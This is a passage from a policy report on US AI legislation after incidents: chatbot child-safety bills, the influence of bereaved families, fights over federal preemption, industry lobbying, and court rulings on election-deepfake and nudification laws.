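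This research covers whether the laws worked more than how they passed. Researchers would need to compare similar bills with and without a victim's name to find out whether the name wins votes. California offers a rough comparison, because it passed SB 243 in 2025 without naming it after anyone. Adam's Law then received 64 votes in the 80-member Assembly, 23 more than it needed, so the name is unlikely to have decided the result. The name may have discouraged opponents from seriously fighting the bill, which would not show up in a vote count.

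A family's story does not guarantee that a bill becomes law. The Raine lawsuit was already national news when Governor Newsom vetoed the stricter chatbot bill, AB 1064, in October 2025. Advocates expressed "deep disappointment", according to Contra Costa News' *Governor Signs Social Media Warning Label and Nudification Legislation* (2025). Much of the bill returned the next year in Adam's Law. Ted Lempert, a former state legislator who runs the advocacy group Children Now, told Lost Coast Outpost that "really horrific events" had persuaded policymakers to act, after years of growing public concern.

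The Kids Online Safety Act shows how much depends on the few people who control the schedule. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House did not. In July 2026, ParentsSOS (2026) was still asking the Senate Commerce Committee to take up the new version, which had 76 cosponsors. Another letter, published by the suicide-prevention charity SAVE, reminded Cruz, the committee's chairman, that he had promised grieving parents that spring to get the bill through committee and into law by the end of the year. By early December, it did not appear to have become law. The parents had won over most senators long before, but they still lacked agreement between the two chambers.

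Families have more obvious influence on what goes into a bill. At the hearing, Furniss asked for safety testing and outside certification before companies released AI products to children, and for families to keep the right to go to court. Durbin said he was working on the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI companies over harm. The sponsors' summary of the GUARD Act instead emphasises a ban, disclosures and criminal penalties. Adam's Law is closer to what Furniss wanted because it includes risk assessments before release, independent audits and a right to sue. Bereaved parents do not always ask for bans, but legislators who want one may still find a family's story useful.

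### Criticisms and the families' answers

Some victims are much easier for politicians to champion than others. The criminologist Nils Christie used the term "ideal victim" for someone the public readily accepts as blameless, often a weak person harmed by a powerful stranger. Hawley stressed that Furniss had supervised her son carefully and that the family went to church. A careless parent, or an adult who became dependent on a chatbot, might have received less sympathy. Victims also need evidence, as the Raines had, and people harmed by a hidden decision often lack it.

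Furniss said she was speaking for the children "who cannot be here to speak for themselves", and Garcia told senators that parents across the country had described similar harm. Their testimony fairly represents other teenagers but does little to represent people with a different kind of injury.

Grief can also keep a bill from getting proper scrutiny. ParentsSOS wanted the committee to take up the Kids Online Safety Act with no amendments, which leaves little room to correct mistakes. The GUARD Act's outright ban covers AI companions but not general chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to The Fulcrum, so it might not have stopped Adam Raine from using the product his parents blame. The bill's criminal penalties could still apply to ChatGPT's maker. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the age checks would affect every user, including adults asking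 anonymously about a medical problem.

In reply to complaints that the bill went too far, Keri Rodrigues, president of the National Parents Union, said that the mothers in the room thought it "didn't come fast enough". Her reply defends acting quickly better than it defends the bill's wording. But families also contributed to the details. After the hearing, Senator Cory Booker asked Matthew Raine in writing when a chatbot should have to stop a dangerous conversation and how it should notify parents. Raine answered in *Questions for the Record* (2025) that teenagers' safety and mental health, not profit or engagement, should set the standard.

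Speaking out is also hard on the families. The Raines testified five months after Adam's death, and Durbin apologised to the parents for making them relive their losses. Furniss said Character.AI had compelled her son to give a deposition while he was living in a mental health facility, against the advice of the people treating him. She told senators that coming forward was worth it if it saved one life, and Garcia wanted her son's story to "mean something".

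The families' efforts may still not produce a law. Mitch Prinstein, the psychologist at the hearing, had warned the Judiciary Committee about social media in 2023 and had seen little federal action since. After the GUARD Act vote, Hawley threatened to force a Senate floor vote on the bill if Senate leaders did not schedule one. Seven months later, he and the families still appear to be waiting for that vote.

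## Why do child-safety rules advance when other AI rules are blocked?

Politicians in Washington who want to stop states from regulating AI have often offered to exempt laws that protect children. Senators included such an exemption in a failed compromise in mid-2025, and President Trump included one in an executive order that December. In the states, AI companies have supported some child-safety bills, partly to influence what the bills require. The federal exemptions can only preserve state laws, so they don't help parents who want Congress to pass a federal law.

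### The 99–1 vote

In June 2025, Republican senators tried to use Trump's tax and spending bill to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The moratorium was the top priority of large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). States that kept enforcing their AI laws would have risked losing federal money for broadband. The Senate's first version tied the moratorium to $500 million in new funds, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, argued that a later version put $42 billion at risk.

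Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the moratorium would undermine state laws on privacy and children's online safety, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. She then agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz that would have cut the ban to five years. States could still have protected children online and artists' voices if their rules did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI (The Star's *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025)). Companies could have used that condition to challenge almost any expensive rule.

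Blackburn abandoned the compromise a day later. She said the provision could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. She and Cantwell proposed deleting the moratorium, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so early on July 1.

Children's safety helped end the compromise, but opponents had several other objections. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents, along with groups from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. Cantwell wanted states to remain free to fight robocalls and regulate self-driving cars. Opposition was narrower than the 99-1 vote suggests, because senators who had supported the moratorium must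 have joined the majority once the deal collapsed.

After the Senate voted to remove the state AI moratorium, politicians from both parties talked about children. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said Congress would not "sell out our kids" to enrich technology billionaires, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). Arkansas's Republican governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, said her state could now protect children from unregulated AI. Child safety was evidently an easy reason to give in public, even for people who also had other reasons.

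The Senate's vote against the moratorium also helped frontier-risk laws, although these senators had mostly defended children, consumers and artists. California enacted SB 53, its frontier-risk law, less than three months later. Under the moratorium, enforcing SB 53 could have cost the state federal money.

### What the executive order exempts

By August 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google were again pressing the White House and Congress to block state AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). On December 11, Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

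The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and to deny some broadband money to states that have them. Section 8 directed two White House advisers to recommend a federal law that would preempt state AI laws conflicting with the administration's policy.

The order bars that recommendation from proposing to preempt "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety. It makes similar exceptions for data centres and for state governments' own purchase and use of AI. Unlike the Cruz–Blackburn compromise, it does not require child-safety laws to avoid burdening AI companies.

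The exemption is narrow. It limits only what the advisers may recommend, and Congress can ignore their recommendations. It does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or the Commerce Department from calling one onerous. It also covers only "otherwise lawful" measures, which excludes any law that violates the First Amendment.

The order does not exempt frontier-risk laws. It directs the Commerce Department to look for state laws that may unconstitutionally force AI developers to disclose or report information, and the FCC to consider a federal reporting standard that would override conflicting state rules. SB 53 consists largely of disclosure and reporting duties, so it is an obvious candidate for both actions.

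Exempting child safety from preemption could also weaken the alliance that defeated the moratorium. Parents' groups, and governors worried mainly about children, would have less reason to fight preemption, leaving frontier-risk laws with fewer defenders.

### The federal proposals of 2026

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use or deployment (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Most chatbot laws would probably survive, because they regulate a service offered to the public. A duty to test a model before release would be harder to classify.

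The draft treats frontier-risk laws differently. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws and still let state attorneys general enforce the new federal standards. Large developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and could owe up to $1 million a day for violations.

Some groups that worry mainly about advanced AI used child safety as an argument against the draft. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection. Industry and labour groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

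Later that month, the White House was offering child-safety laws in negotiations for a three-year block on state AI regulation, according to an Axios report relayed in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). Under the proposed deal, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification rules and the NO FAKES Act, which covers digital imitations of people. Blackburn, who was leading work on the text, had said a year earlier that Congress could not block state laws until it passed measures such as the Kids Online Safety Act, so the White House was offering much of what she had asked for.

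In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Congress does not appear to have passed any of these preemption proposals by early December. For now, the child-safety exemption is an instruction about a bill that does not exist, and preemption threatens state laws but has not displaced them.

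The White House has worked through Congress and, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, has also called legislators in Republican-led states to get AI bills changed.

### Why would a company support a law that restricts it?

A company may support one bill to avoid a stricter one. In September 2025, technology groups preferred SB 243, California's first chatbot law, to the more sweeping AB 1064, according to LexisNexis' *CA Policymakers Zero in on Chatbots* (2025). TechNet, a trade group, ran more than a dozen digital advertisements against AB 1064. TechNet and another group, the Chamber of Progress, each reported spending nearly $200,000 to lobby California's legislature on many bills in the first half of the year (Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*). The governor signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064.

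Companies also have reputations to protect. OpenAI announced new safety features for teenagers soon after Adam Raine's parents sued it. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* suggested that companies making such changes might be trying to prevent federal regulation. A company that has already paid for safeguards loses less if a law requires them, and its competitors may have to add them too.

Uniform rules also save companies money. The California Chamber of Commerce (2026), writing for five business groups, opposed an early version of SB 1119, later named Adam's Law, unless it was amended. But the groups welcomed the bill's use of the age signal that California already required from phones and computers, because companies would not have to build a second system. OpenAI backed SB 1119 and three other California AI bills while asking Congress for mandatory national rules, according to the Washington Examiner's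 *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

A company that helps write a law can also influence which products and harms the law covers. OpenAI tried to do this through a California ballot initiative. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, accused the company of trying to lock his law's protections into the state constitution, where legislators would struggle to strengthen them (Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *Senator Padilla Condemns OpenAI Effort to Stifle Chatbot Protections*).

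OpenAI then worked on a ballot measure with Common Sense Media, the children's group that had sponsored AB 1064. Children Now, another advocacy group, said the measure had many loopholes, and the partners put it on hold. But SB 1119 built on the measure's framework, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. OpenAI had therefore helped develop the bill's framework before its staff negotiated the details.

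### Google and six similar bills

Early in 2026, legislators in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska considered chatbot bills that closely resembled one Oregon had just passed. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found that they shared changes favourable to companies:

- five of the six exempted chatbots inside another service, which could benefit Google and Meta;
- they limited victims' ability to sue, and the most restrictive let only the state attorney general enforce the rules;
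- they applied the extra protections for children only under narrow conditions, such as when a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor.

Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a Hawaii hearing. McQue later reported that Google was helping to write chatbot laws and that technology companies were seeking exemptions for important products. The six bills' similar wording suggests some coordination but does not prove that Google drafted them all.

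Google did not answer Transformer's questions about its role or the exemptions. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google, had not seen a model bill but said Google was "consistent on what they want to see". He thought even the narrow conditions might go too far, because companies might have to collect more data to identify children.

Colorado, Georgia, Idaho and Nebraska later enacted chatbot laws, though amendments may have changed the provisions that Transformer described. Nebraska's law restricts rewards that keep children using a chatbot, and Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes a federal ban on "gamified rewards". Google also wants disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient and a protocol for questions about self-harm. These are real protections, but they still let companies offer chatbots to children.

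Google's plan would create a special regulator for the most advanced models and leave most other harms to existing institutions. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that this division could influence which problems lawmakers see as needing new rules. The plan also shows that a company can favour new institutions for frontier AI, at least at the federal level.

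### OpenAI's reasons for supporting SB 1119

OpenAI (2026) supported SB 1119 in an August 28 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom because the bill combined protections with continued access for teenagers. The company endorsed age checks, risk assessments before release and independent audits. It also argued that chatbots differ from social media because young people use them to learn and create. It said nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. Those categories are very broad, and a teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework may also confide in it.

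OpenAI already offered much of what California's youth AI safety bill required. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026) promoted the company's newly launched ChatGPT for Teens, which applies stronger safeguards automatically and includes parental controls. She also wrote that, without federal action, California could set "a strong standard".

OpenAI cared particularly about memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT use earlier conversations. A June version of the bill would have required deleting children's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to keep them. OpenAI argued that memory helps ChatGPT detect worrying patterns, which is plausible. But memory also helps a chatbot sustain a relationship with a child, which is one of the concerns of the law's supporters. The final law still limits memory by default.

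OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to speak with Newsom the week before the bill passed, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, which cited Politico.

### Do these bills pass because they ask little of companies?

This explanation fits the weaker laws well. Nebraska requires no age checks or time limits and caps penalties at $500,000 per company. California has no such cap, and a negligent violation affecting 100 children could bring a $500,000 penalty there. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, who followed the Hawaii bill, told Transformer that weak laws would let legislators "feel like they did their job" while leaving minors unprotected.

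Lobbying has also weakened stronger bills. TechNet itself told legislators that they had removed an audit requirement from SB 243 after hearing from industry. SB 1119 brought audits back, but legislators softened several other provisions between June and the final vote.

| | SB 1119 in June 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts to parents with linked accounts | Within 12 hours if a child faces a substantial risk of harm | In an imminent emergency, the company may connect the child to a crisis helpline instead |
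| Punitive damages | Available to prosecutors and families | No explicit right |
| Independent audits | Annual, starting 180 days after the attorney general adopts rules | First due in 2029, or 2032 for companies with revenue below $500 million |
| Attorney general's annual report | Required from 2028 | Removed |
| Default time limits | One hour per conversation, two per day | The same |

The business groups had asked for some of these changes, including the removal of punitive damages. The timing does not show who persuaded legislators, and some of the groups' objections had merit. An auditor can check whether a time limit works, but would find it much harder to judge whether a chatbot has harmed a teenager emotionally. The groups also said that businesses audited under European laws had spent millions of dollars on continuous audits. They were less accurate when they urged legislators to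 wait because SB 243 would not take effect until July 2027. TechNet acknowledged that the law's main duties already applied.

Even after these changes, the final law is far stricter than Nebraska's, and only four Assembly members voted against it. A bill that imposes strict requirements on companies can therefore pass, at least when a major developer supports it and the most expensive duties start later. Supporting it may also have been easier for OpenAI than for its smaller competitors, since OpenAI already had a product for teenagers.

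Legislators could still have gone further. The University of San Diego's Children's Advocacy Institute wanted California to borrow from a New York bill that built on AB 1064. EPIC's model *People-First Chatbot Bill* would treat chatbots as products and hold companies responsible for the harm they cause to adults as well as children.

Political incentives are a better explanation than low cost for why federal politicians exempt child-safety laws. Both parties want credit for protecting children, and neither wants to defend a bill that its opponents can describe as letting technology companies exploit children. SB 53 also required fairly little of the largest developers, because they already did much of what it made mandatory. Yet the December order did not exempt it, and the Obernolte–Trahan draft would replace it with federal rules. The order's child-safety exemption has no cost limit, so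 it covers a demanding law like SB 1119 as well as Nebraska's.

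## Why have courts struck down some laws passed after incidents?

Federal judges have ruled against election-deepfake laws in California, Hawaii and Montana, mainly because the laws restricted political speech, including satire, that the First Amendment protects. They also ruled against a second California law because it conflicted with a federal statute on internet platforms. In Minnesota, judges refused to block two deepfake laws because of who had sued and how late they sued, without deciding whether the laws were constitutional.

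### The rules judges apply

The First Amendment limits both Congress and the states. Judges first ask whether a law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its topic or message. Unlike a limit on loudspeaker volume, a ban on fake videos of candidates is content-based, because an official has to look at what a video shows to decide whether the ban applies.

Courts apply strict scrutiny to most laws that restrict speech based on its content, and governments usually fail this test. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest, such as honest elections, and that it is narrowly tailored, meaning that no measure less restrictive of speech would work. Laws that discriminate by viewpoint, favouring one side of a debate, are even harder to defend.

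The First Amendment has no general exception for lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military honours. Governments can still punish fraud and defamation, but such cases usually require proof that the lie did real harm.

Courts can also strike down a law for overbreadth, when it restricts much protected speech along with speech the government may restrict. Under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a court must consider a law's full range of applications and may strike down the whole law only if the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. A law can also be struck down for vagueness if people can't tell what it prohibits.

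Laws that require labels raise a separate problem, because forcing people to add a message changes what they say. Courts are more lenient about required factual disclosures in commercial advertising. But the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applies strict scrutiny to disclosure rules for non-commercial speech, even when the rules are meant only to provide transparency.

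Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a federal statute, protects online platforms from liability for what their users post (Pew Research Center, 2025) and overrides state laws that conflict with it.

### California's ban on deceptive election media

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two election-deepfake laws on September 17, 2024. AB 2839 applied mainly to people who distributed deceptive election media, and AB 2655 to the platforms that carried it.

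AB 2839 banned altered audio or video that a reasonable person would take for authentic, if it was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also banned fakes of election officials and voting equipment that were likely to undermine confidence in a result. The ban applied for 120 days before an election, according to The Washington Times (2025). Anyone who received such material could sue.

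That July, the political parodist Christopher Kohls had posted a video in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it parody, but Newsom denounced it and endorsed laws against such videos. *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, says they sued minutes after Newsom signed the bills. Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked AB 2839 fifteen days later.

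In August 2025, Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled for Kohls, the satirical site The Babylon Bee and another plaintiff (*Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2025). He agreed that California had a compelling interest in protecting its elections. The state's legislative findings had cited the fake Biden robocall, and research suggested that deepfakes could change voters' behaviour. The robocall therefore helped California meet that half of the strict scrutiny test, but the state lost on the other half, narrow tailoring, where the robocall could not help.

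Mendez held that the word "harm" made the law discriminate by viewpoint, because it banned a fake that damaged a candidate but not an equally deceptive one that flattered the candidate. He also found "electoral prospects" too vague, since a fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please the candidate's base and offend other voters. When he asked the state's lawyer whether the Harris parody broke the law, the lawyer took no position.

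The phrase "reasonably likely" in AB 2839 was also a problem because it let people sue before anyone had suffered harm. The law let almost any viewer sue, even over a repost, whereas defamation law limits lawsuits to people injured by a falsehood.

California argued that satirists could avoid liability by adding a label. But the label had to be so large that it would often have filled the screen, and Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". When the state offered to drop the size requirement, he replied that the remaining rule would single out satire for labelling and leave more harmful deception unlabelled.

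The ruling suggests what a lawful version of California's law might contain. The state could have punished falsehoods that actually interfere with voting or intimidate voters, or demonstrably false statements about when, where and how to vote. It could have limited lawsuits to candidates who had suffered actual harm. It could also have relied on existing laws on defamation, privacy and copyright, or paid for fact-checking and public education.

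California cited a robocall that deceived voters about how elections work. A rule against lies about voting procedures would have covered that call, but legislators wrote a law broad enough to also cover a comedian mocking a candidate.

Mendez ordered California not to enforce AB 2839 against the plaintiffs, so the order does not formally protect anyone else. In practice, the state would struggle to enforce a law that a judge has found entirely unconstitutional.

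### The removal duty that Section 230 overrode

AB 2655 required large platforms to remove deceptive election content within 72 hours of a report. Mendez ruled on it from the bench on August 5, 2025. According to Courthouse News, he said he did not need to address the First Amendment arguments because Section 230 overrode the whole statute and no part could survive separately.

The *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) protects only X and Rumble, the two platforms that sued. But according to a court filing published by Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative legal group, California agreed not to enforce the law against any other online service covered by Section 230.

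The state appealed, and in January 2026 its attorney general asked the Ninth Circuit to reinstate the law, as MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reported. X replied that Section 230 protects every decision a platform makes about publishing or removing users' posts. If the appeals court agrees with X, states in its region will have little room to make platforms remove deepfakes, regardless of the deadline a law sets or how it defines a deepfake.

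### Hawaii avoided one of California's mistakes and still lost

The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii struck down Hawaii's Act 191 of 2024 on January 30, 2026, in its *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), although the law did not discriminate by viewpoint on its face. It applied to fakes that might help a candidate as well as those that might do harm. The plaintiffs were The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who wanted to post AI images mocking the governor.

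The Act made it illegal to distribute deceptive election media "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate or changing how people vote. The judge objected that speakers would have to guess at that risk, and that officials could judge it according to their own politics. The judge added that candidates would sue only over fakes that hurt them, so enforcement would probably favour one viewpoint in practice.

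Several definitions were also very broad. The Act covered media made with "digital technology" but did not define the term, which could include the slightest edit to a photograph. It covered distribution "by any means", which the state's lawyer conceded included a private message seen by one person. The restrictions ran from February until the general election in every election year.

The content would have been lawful with a label, but the label had to stay on screen throughout a video, in letters as large as the largest other text. People who altered existing footage also had to cite the original. The judge treated these requirements as compelled speech and quoted Mendez's remark about killing the joke.

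Hawaii's legislature, unlike California's, does not seem to have been given examples of deepfakes that had damaged elections. The judge still found a compelling interest, based on expert evidence. An incident like the robocall may get legislators to act, but Hawaii did not need one to win this part of the case.

Hawaii lost because other measures were available. It already had a law against knowingly spreading false information about the time, place or means of voting. Experts on both sides agreed that teaching people to recognise deepfakes would help, though the state's expert said it would cost more than a ban. In response, the judge cited a Supreme Court principle that a state may not "sacrifice speech for efficiency".

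### Montana and its altered flyers

The Montana case concerned paper flyers on which a political committee, Accountability in State Government, had altered photographs of candidates to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained under the state's 2025 deepfake law, SB 25, and the campaign regulator opened an investigation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, a page on a lawyer's website that tracks such cases.

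Montana's law requires disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). The committee sued in May 2026, and on September 16 a federal judge temporarily barred the state from enforcing the law against it. The judge found that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored. The regulator had said he would dismiss the complaints, but the judge held that this did not end the case.

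Requiring a label instead of imposing a ban therefore does not guarantee that an election-deepfake law will survive in court. The ruling is a problem for other states because most have chosen to require labels. Their laws may still be easier to defend if they treat favourable and unfavourable fakes alike, exempt satire and require only a modest label.

The order protected only the committee and its treasurer, former legislator Dan Bartel. The judge cited *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court limited judges' power to protect people who are not part of a case. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, reported that the state could not stop the committee or Bartel from using AI-generated ads in that year's election.

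### Why Minnesota's election law has lasted longer

Minnesota's 2023 law is in some ways harsher than California's. It criminalizes sharing a realistic fake in the 90 days before a vote, and in certain other periods, without the depicted person's consent and with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. A state or local candidate who breaks the law must give up the nomination or office.

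Kohls challenged this law too, over the same Harris video. Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had shared the video without a label, joined him. On February 9, 2026, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, refused to block the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reproduces much of the decision.

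The court held that Kohls had no standing, the right to sue that comes from facing a real injury. Minnesota's law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe, and his parody label put the video outside that definition. He could not rely on the same label under California's law, which had required one of a particular size. The ruling also narrows Minnesota's law, which had looked like a ban on labelled fakes.

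Franson did have standing, but she had waited 16 months to sue and had voted for the law herself. The judges decided only that the delay justified refusing temporary relief, and left the free-speech question to the lower court. The plaintiffs petitioned for a rehearing in March, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*.

X brought its own case against the Minnesota law and lost an early ruling on December 3, 2025, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*. The judge found no sign that the law would injure X, because the company was unlikely to spread deepfakes recklessly itself, according to FindLaw. In California, X could easily show that AB 2655 affected it, because that law explicitly required platforms to remove content.

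### Minnesota's nudification ban

Minnesota enacted a ban on nudification technology on May 7, 2026, with 197 legislators in favour and one against, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect.

A judge refused xAI an emergency order on July 31 and a longer injunction on September 4. The company appealed the same day. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge's main reason was that xAI had waited almost three months to sue. The judge also found that the balance of harms strongly favoured the state, but did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticised the ruling for treating the loss of First Amendment rights as less than irreparable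 because of the delay.

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) argued in its brief that xAI had effectively conceded that the ban had many constitutional uses. Under *Moody*, xAI would have to show that the unconstitutional uses outweighed the constitutional ones. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought Minnesota had a stronger case than California because intimate images are much easier to regulate than political speech. That seems right, although the ban covers the technology itself and could also affect lawful images.

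### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Courts could judge chatbot laws very differently depending on whether they treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The May 2025 ruling against Character.AI in the Setzer case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, left that question open. The judge declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but allowed the company to raise its users' First Amendment rights, including their right to receive speech. The parties then settled, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

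xAI makes a broader claim in a lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, arguing that an AI model is itself a form of protected expression, according to LexisNexis (2026). If courts accept this, almost any rule about how a company builds a model could become a free-speech case.

Age checks have stronger legal support. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages. It applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for a law to pass than strict scrutiny, because states may keep such material from children and the law burdened adults only incidentally.

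The Texas case does not settle whether states can require age checks for chatbots, because chatbots mostly produce text that is not pornographic. But a federal appeals court has already relied on it to defend age checks in HB3, a Florida law restricting children's use of social media. *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that the court ignored a limit in the Texas decision, which concerned sexual material. One of the appeals judges dissented.

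Rules on a product's design may also be easier to defend in court than rules on what it says. EPIC, which supports design rules, welcomed a decision that some addictive features of social media are not protected speech. It argues that companies have been losing more often since *Moody* required them to explain exactly which activities are expressive. By that reasoning, Nebraska's limit on unpredictable rewards and California's default time limits should be more likely to survive than the states' restrictions on simulated romance, which depend on a chatbot's words.

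### The TAKE IT DOWN Act and frontier-risk laws

Like AB 2655, the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove content within days. But the argument used to strike down AB 2655 would be much weaker against a federal statute, because Congress can make exceptions to its own laws. The Act could still be challenged on free-speech grounds, especially over the removal duty, which critics expect people to abuse. The criminal offence is easier to defend because it requires harm or intent and exempts matters of public concern, limits that AB 2839 lacked.

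The main constitutional risk for SB 53, California's frontier-risk law, is that it compels disclosure by requiring developers to publish their safety plans. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderate content, and that decision would help a developer challenging SB 53.

In a more recent case, a district judge refused xAI's request for an injunction against a California law requiring AI companies to disclose what is in their training data. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that California has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision. The Ninth Circuit's ruling may affect SB 53, although a description of training data is a simpler factual disclosure than a company's plan for preventing a catastrophe.

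In April 2026, the Trump administration's AI litigation task force joined xAI's suit against the Colorado AI Act, which concerns discrimination by AI systems. LexisNexis called this the administration's first formal challenge to a state AI law. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal group, credited the task force with a win and reported that the Commerce Department was late with its evaluation of state laws. The FCC could not start considering a federal disclosure standard until that evaluation came out, so the delay postponed one possible threat to SB 53.

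### Does haste cause defeat?

The record does not show that the laws passed soonest after an incident, or after the least debate, did worst in court, as we would expect if hurried lawmaking were the main problem.

| Law | Enacted | What it restricted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota election law | May 2023, before the robocall | Spreading believable fakes to influence an election | Injunction refused; constitutionality undecided |
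| California AB 2839 | September 2024 | Spreading fakes likely to harm a candidate or confidence in a result | Unconstitutional |
| California AB 2655 | September 2024 | Platforms' handling of election fakes | Overridden by Section 230 |
| Hawaii Act 191 | 2024 | Spreading fakes that risk harming a candidate or changing votes | Unconstitutional |
| Montana SB 25 | 2025 | Negative AI ads without a disclaimer | Blocked for the plaintiffs |
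| Minnesota nudification ban | May 2026 | Tools that make fake intimate images | Injunction refused; constitutionality undecided |

How quickly a law passed does not seem to explain whether courts blocked it. Montana acted at least a year after the robocall, and a judge still blocked its law. California's two bills spent about seven months in the legislature. Minnesota's nudification ban became law eleven weeks after a House committee heard it, yet judges have twice refused to block it.

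The subject of the law predicts the result better than the time legislators spent on it. All four laws that lost concerned election content. Location may also matter, because California, Hawaii and Montana are in the Ninth Circuit, which has demanding precedents on compelled speech, and Minnesota is in a different circuit. Six laws and two undecided cases are too few to separate these explanations reliably.

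Haste may still have made some of the laws worse. The Hawaii judge found no sign in the legislative history that lawmakers had considered less restrictive measures, and Mendez said California had not shown that it explored any. Legislators under pressure to respond to an incident are likely to skip that step. Kohls's lawyers say that California's legislature, in coordination with Newsom's office, replaced an exception for satire in AB 2839 with the labelling rule. The lawyers are not neutral, but the labelling rule was one of the reasons the state lost.

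Legislatures could have avoided many of these faults by defining their terms, requiring actual harm, limiting who can sue and exempting satire. Maryland's 2026 law, which sets conditions on falsehood and harm, is closer to that model. Louisiana's labelling law depends partly on damage to a candidate's reputation, so it may face the same objection that succeeded against California.

Only the challengers' own delay clearly affected these cases, not anyone else's. Kohls sued California immediately and won an injunction in about two weeks. Franson and xAI waited, and judges counted the delay against them. A law can therefore stay in force for months or years because its opponents were slow to challenge it, so its survival is a poor measure of how well it was drafted.

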